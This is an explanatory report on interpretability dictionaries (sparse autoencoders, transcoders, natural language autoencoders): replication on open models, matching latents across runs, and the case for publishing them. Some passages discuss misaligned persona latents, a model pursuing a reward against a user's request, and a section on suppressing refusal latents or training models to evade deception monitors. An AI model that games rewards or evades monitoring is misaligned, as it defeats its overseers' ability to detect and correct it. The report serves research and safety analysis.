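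One of Anthropic's examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku carried over well to Gemma 2 2B. When Gemma has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has latents for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas latents with ones for California changes the answer to Sacramento. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint report on what they had learned from such graphs and which problems remained.

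The open versions can't reproduce everything. With ordinary transcoders, a concept that persists through the model can appear as a long chain of latents, where Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder might need only one. The original method also fixes the attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. Newer tools have begun to address this, judging by an April 2026 Neuronpedia post titled "Circuit Tracing w/ Attention". A two-billion-parameter model may also lack some of the larger model's abilities, perhaps including rhyme planning, and its graphs can't show abilities it lacks.

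### Persona latents in Llama and Qwen

Andy Arditi's team began its project before it knew about OpenAI's persona work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* overlapped with much of that project, so the team stopped and published what it had as *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). The post describes latents in a Llama and a Qwen chat model that become more active after fine-tuning makes the models misaligned.

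This is weaker than a full replication because the team describes its results as initial. Its strength is that both groups had the idea independently and found similar latents in different models. Only OpenAI can run the experiment on GPT-4o, but anyone can now try it with the team's SAEs, which Neuronpedia hosts with a steering tool.

Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Soligo and colleagues that found the direction without an SAE. They subtracted a small open model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made several different misaligned models behave better. An SAE's training objective can't have produced these effects.

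### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's main interpretability release of 2026 follows the same pattern as circuit-tracer, in which Anthropic published the method and trained examples for other companies' models. In May, Anthropic released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with the training code. The paper's findings are mostly about Claude, but Anthropic kept the Claude NLAs private.

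An NLA is a successor to the trained dictionary rather than another kind of dictionary. One language model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second estimates the original activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. An NLA has no fixed list of latents, so L0, latent labels and most of the file settings in this report don't apply.

NLAs are also far larger than SAEs. In the NLA for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that writes the text has 71 billion parameters and the model that reads it has 47 billion, according to Hugging Face's *NLA Models* page. Together they have about 110 times as many parameters as Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. For the Gemma 3 27B NLA, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised explained variance from 38% to 71%.

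NLAs' main weakness is that their text often includes false details, and outsiders can study this problem using the open NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than specific claims, and anyone can now test whether that holds for Gemma and Llama. The open NLAs differ from the private ones in their training data. Half of the activations in the open NLAs' main training stage came from chat data, while about 95% of the data for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining text.

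Researchers outside Anthropic still cannot check the findings about Claude. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA text suggested that the model was treating the user as someone who really spoke that language, and this clue led the team to faulty training data. Nobody outside Anthropic has those early versions or that data.

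In another experiment, the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. According to the paper's appendix, this "appears non-replicable on the public API", so outsiders can't reliably reproduce even the behaviour that the NLA was supposed to explain.

Anthropic still uses private SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA text generally agreed strongly with SAE latents. They also gave both tools to AI agents that had to work out why a specially trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was misbehaving. The NLA helped the agents find the underlying cause, but the SAE didn't reliably help. This could reflect a weakness of SAEs in general or of this particular one, and outsiders can't run the usual checks to find out which because the SAE is private.

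### What a successful replication shows

A replication on a small open model is good evidence that a method works outside the lab that invented it. Nanda's SAEs, which took half a day on one GPU, settled that question for Anthropic's first paper. Such a replication is much weaker evidence about the closed model. Finding persona latents in Llama makes it more plausible that GPT-4o has one, but doesn't show that OpenAI's latent gives a warning when 5% of the data is bad, because that figure depends on GPT-4o, the fine-tuning data and the SAE.

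The crosscoder case shows why it matters how a replication differs from the original. If a flaw in the training objective produces a result, a second group using the same objective will probably get it too, so agreement between the first three crosscoders was weaker evidence than it seemed. The persona finding is better supported because Soligo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

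Results can also change with model size. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error, and that many latents still responded to a mixture of things, especially in GPT-4. A recipe that gives clear latents in GPT-2 Small may therefore give more mixed ones in a commercial model. A failed replication in a small model is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability being studied or the new code may have a bug.

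Labs could make replications more informative without releasing a private dictionary by running the same experiment with the same code on their own model and an open one, then publishing both sets of numbers. Outsiders could check the open model's numbers exactly and see how closely they matched the private model's. Gao and colleagues came close to this by studying both GPT-2 Small and GPT-4, but they ran some experiments on only one of them.

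## Combining results from different dictionaries

Researchers can build on earlier work with dictionaries only if they can apply findings from one dictionary to another. Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one SAE is unrelated to latent 500 in another, even if both come from the same recipe, model and layer. To combine results from two dictionaries, researchers first have to work out which latents correspond, and many have no counterpart.

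### Matching latents

The usual method compares decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if any latent in the other SAE has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). A cosine that high is unlikely to occur by chance, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to right angles. When He and colleagues placed 32,768 random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine between any two was 0.09.

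Suppose dictionary A has the directions A1 = (1, 0, 0), A2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and A3 = (0, 0, 1), and dictionary B has B1 = (0, 0.6, 0.8), B2 = (0.96, 0.28, 0) and B3 = (0, 1, 0). They all have length 1, so multiplying the corresponding entries and adding the results gives the cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Every latent in A has a match in B, but A1 and A2 both match B2, and B3 has no match in A. The sharing rate is therefore 100% counting from A and 67% counting from B. A one-to-one matching avoids this difference by giving each latent a single partner and choosing the pairs with the highest total cosine. Here the pairs are A1–B2, A2–B3 and A3–B1. The cosine between A2 and B3 is only 0.6, too low to count as a match, so two of the three latents are shared in either direction. The choice of method seems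 to matter less in real dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found that one-to-one matching changed the sharing rate of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Latents with similar directions also tend to have similar meanings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model compare the labels of matched latents from two training runs. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10 for similarity, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. A stricter test is whether removing either latent changes the model's output in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting both how many matched pairs pass such a test and how many have a high cosine. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so the same cosine threshold may mean different things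 at different depths.

### How much changes with the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the seed for the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of 131,000 latents were shared between seeds for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M.

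Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only gradually. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were rarely active, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A group using only the second SAE could easily have missed the citation latent.

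More training data makes dictionaries more alike. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the 5-million-token SAEs came close to the reference on loss recovered and on finding known concepts, so two dictionaries can have similar benchmark scores but largely different latents.

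*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of random seeds, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. The average latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs.

| Study | Model and hook point | Latents | Training tokens | Cosine of 0.7 required for | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131K | – | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
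| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | 8 billion | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2, residual stream | 3,072 | 5 million | Decoder | 47% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 1 billion | Decoder | 75% |

The often-quoted 30% therefore does not apply to all SAEs. The two GPT-2 studies used the same rule on neighbouring layers, and the much longer training in the second probably explains most of the difference. The second study's SAEs were also wider, which would normally reduce sharing. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents almost never reappeared.

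### The most important latents

Many researchers rank latents by importance, measured by how much worse the model's predictions become when they set a latent to zero, and then study the top few. Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were less reproducible than random ones in five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

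The cause is the dominant direction that also distorts FVU. If its contribution to an activation is (6, 0, 0), one run may rebuild this from the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at strength 5, because their second components cancel. Another run may use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which work equally well. Every latent from the first run has a cosine of 0.36 with every latent from the second, so none of them match.

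Setting the first latent to zero leaves (3, −4, 0). The sideways error of 4 interferes with the directions that describe the text, so the latent looks extremely important. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution. In four of the affected models, this reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

They fixed the problem by removing the dominant direction from the activations, training the SAE on the rest, and adding the direction back after decoding. In the affected models, sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the fix mainly changes which latents reach the top of the ranking.

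Users of a published dictionary can get most of the benefit without retraining by finding the dominant direction and excluding from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with it is at least 0.01. This excluded less than 4% of active latents in each model, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 were shared. The step matters less for Gemma 2, where the original top 50 already had sharing rates of 87% and 92%.

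The matched latents also seem to have the same effect on the model. Delisle and Tan edited five latents at a time to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". Using the matching latents from another seed gave success rates within half a percentage point of the originals. The rates were low in the affected models, at 4–32% with the corrected ranking, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

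### Shared spaces without shared latents

In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Fragments of words were mentioned in 39% of the labels for unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. Removing randomly chosen unstable latents did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

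This result and the finding about important latents can both be true, though they seem to conflict because both studies used GPT-2. The latents that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of those in Delisle and Tan's SAEs, so a random sample of unstable latents would contain few of them.

An unstable latent can still reflect something real in the model. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). No cosine between the two sets is above 0.67, so no latents match. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so any vector that can be written as a weighted sum of one set can also be written as a weighted sum of the other.

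Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in the unstable latents. The main directions in the space these latents spanned in one run approximated those in other runs well. The team also made artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because the unstable latents effectively filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, and any two spaces of that size overlap a good deal by chance. Delisle and Tan accounted for this by comparing the overlap between runs with the overlap expected by chance, using the latents closest to the dominant direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in GPT-2 was 0.68, only slightly above the 0.59 expected by chance. The result from Pythia-6.9B is much more convincing,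 with an overlap of 0.27 against 0.03 expected by chance.

This means that a claim about a group of latents may still hold in a different dictionary even if claims about the individual latents do not. For example, removing everything in a shared space should have a similar effect regardless of which run's latents are used to describe it.

### Transferring attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are harder to transfer because they link many latents at once. Li tested this with SAEs from different seeds at two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Li wrote each latent's decoder direction as a weighted sum of a few directions from the other seed, instead of matching each latent to a single partner. Only 20% of the decoder directions needed just one direction from the other seed.

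Li scored each transferred graph on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an empty graph. For the complete graph, the weighted sums scored 0.57 and one-to-one matching scored 0.22. Replacing each latent number in a graph with its nearest equivalent would therefore lose most of the information.

Published graphs normally include only active latents, which causes a further loss of information. Li took the part of each graph that involved the first SAE's active latents and transferred it to the second SAE. The score was 0.85 when the transfer used all the second SAE's latents, but 0.47 when it used only the active ones. Most of the missing information was in latents just below the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

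Two graphs that show different latents may therefore describe much the same computation. People who publish graphs could make them easier to compare by including the latents that narrowly missed selection. Li's results come from one small model, so the test is worth repeating on a larger one.

### Dictionaries of different widths

When one dictionary is wider than the other, their latents cannot all be matched by number or one-to-one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues studied this case in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by adding latents from a wide SAE to a narrow one, one at a time. A latent that improves the reconstruction supplies something the narrow SAE lacked, while one that makes it worse probably duplicates something already there.

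In GPT-2, a cosine similarity of about 0.7 roughly separated the two groups. With that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE counted as new compared with an SAE half as wide. One of the new latents responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the narrower SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The threshold for Gemma Scope was 0.4, so counts of new latents from the two models are not directly comparable.

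The remaining latents can correspond in several ways. A broad latent can split, as when Bricken and colleagues' latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three in a wider SAE. Latents can also merge. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a narrow SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A wide SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, only one of which is active for a blue square. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine-latent solution even though the wide SAE has learned nothing new.

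Merging can also make the 0.7 rule unreliable. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and contribute equally, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each. A "blue square" latent would therefore count as a match for "blue", although it does not activate on blue circles. A latent that combined three such concepts would have a cosine of 0.58 with each and match none of them. It is safer to link each latent to all similar latents in the other dictionary and compare whole groups, as Leask and colleagues did.

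Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a wide one to look for merged latents. The small SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Because narrow SAEs miss some features and wide ones contain combinations, the researchers conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further.

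The evidence that narrow SAEs are incomplete is strong. He et al. found a similar example in Llama Scope, where the wider SAE had a latent for Brexit and the closest latent in the narrower ones was about historical movements in general. The evidence that wide latents are combinations of narrow ones is less complete. The small SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the wide SAE's directions, so some wide latents may not be just combinations. A paper that reports "the latent for X" should give the SAE's width, because an SAE of another width may have several such latents or none.

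### From a base model to its chat version

Using a base model's dictionary on the chat version avoids the matching problem because the latents keep their numbers, but how well they fit might change. He et al. tested this by running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 real conversations and applying 64 residual-stream SAEs trained on the base model.

Except at the last layer, the SAEs did not damage predictions noticeably more on the chat model than on the base model, or use many more latents. For the wide SAE at layer 15, inserting the reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model but only 0.090 in the chat model. He and colleagues warn against reading this as a better fit, since predictions on the chat data may be less sensitive to errors.

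Results for one model family may not apply to another. For example, a base-model SAE had a high L0 on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Even when loss is low, some latents may have changed meaning. Before applying a base-model label to a chat model, users should look at real conversations where the latent activates most strongly.

Fine-tuned dictionaries, such as the chat-model SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, are a useful middle course because each latent began with the same number and direction as in the base-model SAE. Many latents have probably stayed close to their original directions, and users can check this by calculating the cosine similarity between latents with the same number.

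### One shared dictionary or several

These difficulties are a good argument for everyone using the same public dictionary. A paper can then cite a latent by number, and others can look it up, test its label and add to what is known about it. He et al. hoped that shared SAEs would become a "common language" for researchers. Lamsiyah et al. found that differences in design, evaluation and experimental settings make it hard to draw conclusions across studies. A shared dictionary removes at least one of those differences.

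Leask and colleagues could test their method on Gemma 2 without training their own SAEs because they used two from Gemma Scope. Anthropic's circuit-tracer and Chanin's audit of SAEBench also used Gemma Scope, so others can repeat that work on the same latents.

A whole field risks studying the accidents of one training run. Gemma Scope is already an example. In 2024 Balagansky and colleagues used it to match latents between neighbouring layers and reported good results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the suite had started from the same seed. Latents with the same number at different layers may therefore have started out alike, which would make them easier to match. Paulo and Belrose think the good results probably depend on this, which nobody could have discovered by rerunning the analysis on the same files.

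Groups that share a dictionary can also miss the same concepts. If the dictionary lacks a latent for some concept, ten groups can search for one and all find nothing. With ten separate dictionaries, at least one group might have found it.

A common reference dictionary, plus a second run for checking important findings, is a better compromise than separate dictionaries for every project, which would be wasteful. Results from GPT-2 suggest that even one extra run would be informative. In that model, 10% of latents were unstable and 75% had a match in a typical second run. An unstable latent has at most a 5% chance of a match, so fewer than 1% of the matched latents would be unstable (0.10 × 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 0.7%). A publisher could do this comparison once and mark each latent as matched or unmatched in the reference files.

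### Making consistency a goal

Song and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs when designing and evaluating SAEs. They propose reporting the average cosine, ignoring sign, over the best one-to-one matching. In the toy example at the start of this section, that average is (0.96 + 0.60 + 0.80) / 3, or 0.79.

Their best TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. The toy dictionaries score almost the same with only two out of three latents shared, so this does not mean that 80% of the latents were shared. The score is also an average over common and rare latents. The rarest group had an average cosine of 0.51 and the most common 0.96, so safety researchers looking for rare behaviour would benefit least.

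If different training runs produced consistent dictionaries, people could reuse labels and other findings when someone trains a new SAE. Song and colleagues also think consistency would make private dictionaries more credible. If a lab reports that a latent appeared in five separate runs, outsiders who cannot inspect the latent have more reason to believe that it reflects something in the model.

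One objection is that a single run is enough for exploration, and that requiring stability across runs could discourage new ideas. Song and colleagues accept this for early work but want stronger evidence for claims about causes or safety. Others argue that a dictionary is only one useful way of dividing up the activations, so there is no correct set of latents for different runs to agree on. That may be right, but a dictionary is still more useful if other researchers who repeat the training get the same latents.

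Training can make dictionaries more consistent but less accurate. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of latents were stable in ReLU SAEs, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs with a similar L0. But the ReLU SAEs explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found TopK more consistent than ReLU, perhaps because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that lowered the average.

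Delisle and Tan explored this trade-off by penalizing the strengths of active latents while training TopK SAEs. With a very strong penalty on Pythia-1.4B, 93% of latents were shared between runs, but the FVU outside the dominant direction rose from 0.23 to 0.54. A mild penalty on GPT-2 raised sharing from 46% to 57% across the dictionary and from 6% to 95% among the top 50 latents, while changing accuracy by less than 1%. Publishers who train TopK dictionaries should probably try a mild penalty and report consistency and accuracy together.

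Another option is to build one dictionary from several training runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. They pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. A dictionary like this would make a good shared reference, but it requires extra training runs and would leave out many of the latents that only one run finds, such as the one for country names in court citations. Publishers should therefore keep the original dictionaries available too.

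## Deciding whether a lab should publish its dictionaries

By 2023, interpretability researchers were debating whether to publish their work. A common view was that they should publish by default, because making AI safe is hard and needs many people, but hold back findings that would advance capabilities faster than safety. This rule is hard to apply to a dictionary, because a dictionary is a large file specific to one model rather than a general finding. Outsiders also need the model's activations to use a dictionary, so releasing one matters most when the model's weights are already public.

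### Saving others the training

When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, they hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". The free dictionaries did attract researchers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models in *AxBench*, and preferred models with ready-made SAEs so that they wouldn't have to train their own. They stopped at the 9B model because the 27B SAEs had no public list of labels.

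*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology requests, needed SAEs for two generations of Gemma. The team used Gemma Scope for its main Gemma 2 results, but had to train its own SAE for Gemma 4 because Google had not released one. The team couldn't train at Google's scale. It trained another SAE, for Gemma 2, with 6,144 latents on a laptop graphics card with 4 GB of memory.

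People who need a specialised dictionary can start from a public one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs at four layers and kept most of the original training settings. The researchers had to estimate each layer's scaling constant because the Gemma Scope team had folded it into the weights.

Publishing dictionaries probably doesn't prevent much duplicate training. Few groups could afford to train the Gemma Scope dictionaries themselves, so without the release, most of the research that uses them would have used smaller models or not happened.

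### Letting more people take part

Goodfire said it released its Llama SAEs to speed up interpretability research, especially on large models. Decode gives a similar reason for its free tools and data, and argues that raising the chance of a good outcome from AI by even 0.01% would be worth many lives in expectation. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 800,000. The 0.01% is only an illustration, and the calculation doesn't include any harm that open tools might do.

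Looking at who uses the releases gives better evidence. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested Gemma Scope SAEs at the Technical University of Denmark. Most parts of their experiment run within a day on one H100 machine, and some run on a consumer graphics card.

A larger field has drawbacks too. Many machine learning researchers care more about performance than safety, and they can download the same files. Public dictionaries may also lead people to choose a tool because it is available rather than because it is the best one. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. Their team's public suite may have contributed to any overinvestment.

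### Testing safety claims and finding mistakes

Lieberum and colleagues hoped Gemma Scope would eventually help protect against deception and manipulation by AI agents. The Qwen team suggests that SAEs could help detect hidden objectives and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Outsiders can test such claims much more thoroughly if they have the dictionary. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write that the field has no standard way to audit its experiments, so people working in areas such as medical AI can't certify that a finding is valid. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but their methods differed too much to compare the results.

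Many of the most important safety claims are about closed commercial models, and researchers can't test those claims with a public SAE for Gemma.

Publishing has helped find mistakes. The first Gemma Scope release included SAEs for chat models, but the team had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no replies written by the model. Smith and colleagues later found that training on real chat replies made these SAEs better at detecting harmful requests. Their finding matched an outside result from Kissane and colleagues, and the team used this approach in Gemma Scope 2.

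*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checked public latent labels across languages, scripts and rewordings. It used released SAEs and labels in order to audit what people really use. The main pattern held for three sizes of Gemma 3 and, broadly, for Llama 3.1 8B.

A lab could pay for some of this checking privately, but it would have to know what to look for. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested Qwen-Scope from outside the lab and showed how sensitive its accuracy scores are to extreme activations. The tests didn't fix the problem, though, and users still need the Qwen team to supply its cutoff.

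### Whether interpretability makes models stronger

The main safety argument against publishing is that understanding a model makes it easier to improve. Interpretability research could lead directly to a better design, prompt other researchers to look for one, or give developers tools that speed up their ordinary work.

The debate in 2023 was partly about H3, a language-model architecture whose designers drew on Anthropic's research into how transformers copy earlier patterns in a text. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of no real capability gain from using such research, especially none that had lasted as models grew. The commenter warned that this was thin evidence, because few new designs of any kind last and a single success could have a very large effect.

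*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by contrast, credits long study of attention, including its unusually large values, with many fundamental improvements to models. But much of that work was informal analysis, and none of the paper's examples involves a dictionary.

*Qwen-Scope* is a more direct test because it aims to use SAEs for model development. Its goal is to make interpretability "a practical interface for controlling, auditing, and improving LLMs", which is close to what the critics fear.

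### Unwanted language switching

Multilingual models occasionally switch to the wrong language mid-answer. The Qwen team found that a Chinese-language latent's score rose over the tokens before a switch into Chinese. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made switching less common.

The team then used this finding in fine-tuning. For each language, they chose latents that were much more active on that language than on others, and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

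L = L_text + λ Σ ReLU(f_s(x) − α_s)

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the training text, f_s(x) is the score of latent s before selection, and α_s is that latent's average score in the language of the text. The sum covers the latents for the unwanted language, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a Chinese latent averages −2 on English text, a score of 1 on an English token adds 3 to the sum, while a score of −3 adds nothing. If the cutoff were zero instead of the average, a rise from −2 to −0.5 would also add nothing.

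The table gives the percentage of answers that switched after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples. The middle column gives the results for a comparison method that the team calls "SFT+Penalty".

| Model | Switch into | Ordinary fine-tuning | SFT+Penalty | With SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
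| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The SAE method cut switching by more than half in 10 of 12 comparisons, which include a second set of runs with 110,000 examples. In the other two, both for Chinese in the 8B model, it did only slightly better than the comparison method. Some general abilities improved and others declined. In the 110,000-example test for Chinese, the 8B model gained 2.4 points on a coding benchmark but lost 2.9 on a common-sense benchmark and 2.1 on a general knowledge test.

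### Endless repetition

A model can also get stuck repeating the same text until it reaches its length limit. To find the latents involved, the Qwen team compared each repeated token's activations at its first and last appearance, and picked the latents whose activations had risen most. Strengthening these latents caused repetition in normal answers, and suppressing them reduced it in repetitive ones.

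The team used these latents to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. They couldn't simply penalise the latents, because the latents are also active when a model repeats something for a good reason, such as copying out the options in a multiple-choice question.

In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to prefer the ones with higher rewards. It learns little about rare faults because it seldom produces them. If one answer in 1,000 repeats endlessly, a group of eight answers has only a 0.8% chance of including such an answer. The team therefore steered one answer in each group towards repetition, so the model regularly saw the fault and could learn to avoid it.

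They tested this on models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, using about 10,000 held-out prompts. Repetition fell sharply early in training and ended very low in all three, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly.

The method also improved results on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The three models scored 52.4%, 72.4% and 82.4%, compared with 46.5%, 71.0% and 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that a model stuck in a loop never reaches its answer. On an instruction-following test, the smallest model did slightly better than with ordinary training, but the two larger ones did 1.0 to 1.5 points worse.

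The team first tried to steer the model towards better answers, but steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. This result is useful for the capability debate because it suggests that the latents were better for removing a known fault than for adding a skill.

### Toxicity and safety training

The Qwen team used 5,000 labelled texts in each of 13 languages for its toxicity classifier. In each language, they searched 4,000 of these texts for latents that were active much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. They flagged any new text that activated at least one of these latents. This method required no further training, and a user can see which latent and token caused each flag.

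In English, the best version scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed toxic texts and false alarms. Choosing the latents with a tenth of the examples kept about 99% of the performance. Latents chosen on English text also worked well in Russian and French, but much worse in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

The classifier would do worse in practice than its F1 of 0.90 suggests, because half of the test texts were toxic. That score could mean catching 450 of 500 toxic texts and wrongly flagging 50 of 500 clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 messages were toxic, it would flag 90 toxic messages and 990 clean ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. The team also does not compare the classifier with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, which is a serious gap given Google DeepMind's results with such probes.

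The team also used SAEs to help write safety training data. They looked for safety-related latents that the existing examples never activated, wrote new prompts to match those latents' labels, and kept only the prompts that activated the intended latent. A Qwen3-8B model trained on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 of the new ones scored 77.75% for safety accuracy, compared with 71.75% for a model trained on 8,000 real examples.

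The improvement came entirely from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. The success rate of harmful requests rose slightly, from 22% to 24%, so the model became more useful but no harder to misuse.

Qwen-Scope helps both safety and capability, but most of the measured gains are in reliability and usefulness. It also uses SAEs to estimate which benchmarks contain redundant questions, and across 17 benchmarks these estimates had a correlation of about 0.85 with rankings based on real model scores. Developers could use this to compare versions of a model with less testing.

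These results are a reason to take the capability argument seriously, but a weak reason to keep the files private. A competitor can't use Qwen's SAEs on its own model, and a company able to train a leading model can easily afford to train SAEs for it. A competitor would want the methods instead, and the team also tested the language-switching method on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Withholding the files would mainly affect small developers who build on Qwen.

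### Weakening safeguards

Someone could use a dictionary to find latents related to refusal and then try to suppress them. The Qwen team acknowledges that interpretability research still lacks adequate protection against misuse, and relies on licence terms to forbid such misuse. Goodfire went further and removed some latents before releasing its 70B SAE.

Publishing a dictionary for an open-weight model probably adds little risk, because anyone who can run the dictionary on the model can also fine-tune the model, which usually changes its behaviour more effectively. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the extra risk from their own SAE method insignificant by comparison. The argument is weaker for a closed model that users can't fine-tune, because a service that let them steer its latents would give them a new way to change its behaviour.

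Publishing can also weaken a lab's own monitoring. If a lab uses certain latents to watch for deception, other developers could train models to keep those latents inactive. The Qwen team's language penalty shows how easy it is to add such a goal to training. In that case the unwanted behaviour became rarer along with the latent's activity, but a model trained to keep a deception latent inactive might instead learn to deceive in ways the latent doesn't detect. The lab therefore has a good reason to keep at least some of the latents it uses for monitoring, and the related tests, private.

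### Training data, trade secrets and staff time

A dictionary release can expose training data most directly through its pages of example texts. If a lab searches its own data for the passages that activate each latent most, it may publish private or copyrighted text. It can avoid this by searching public text instead, as OpenAI did when it interpreted latents in GPT-4o.

The latents reveal much less. Common topics are more likely to get their own latents, so a list of labels gives some idea of what was in the training text. But almost two years after Gemma Scope came out, Jørgensen and Hansen could only speculate about whether its training data included Stack Exchange posts. An open-weight model's files already reveal its size and layout, but publishing a closed model's dictionary would reveal at least the width of its residual stream.

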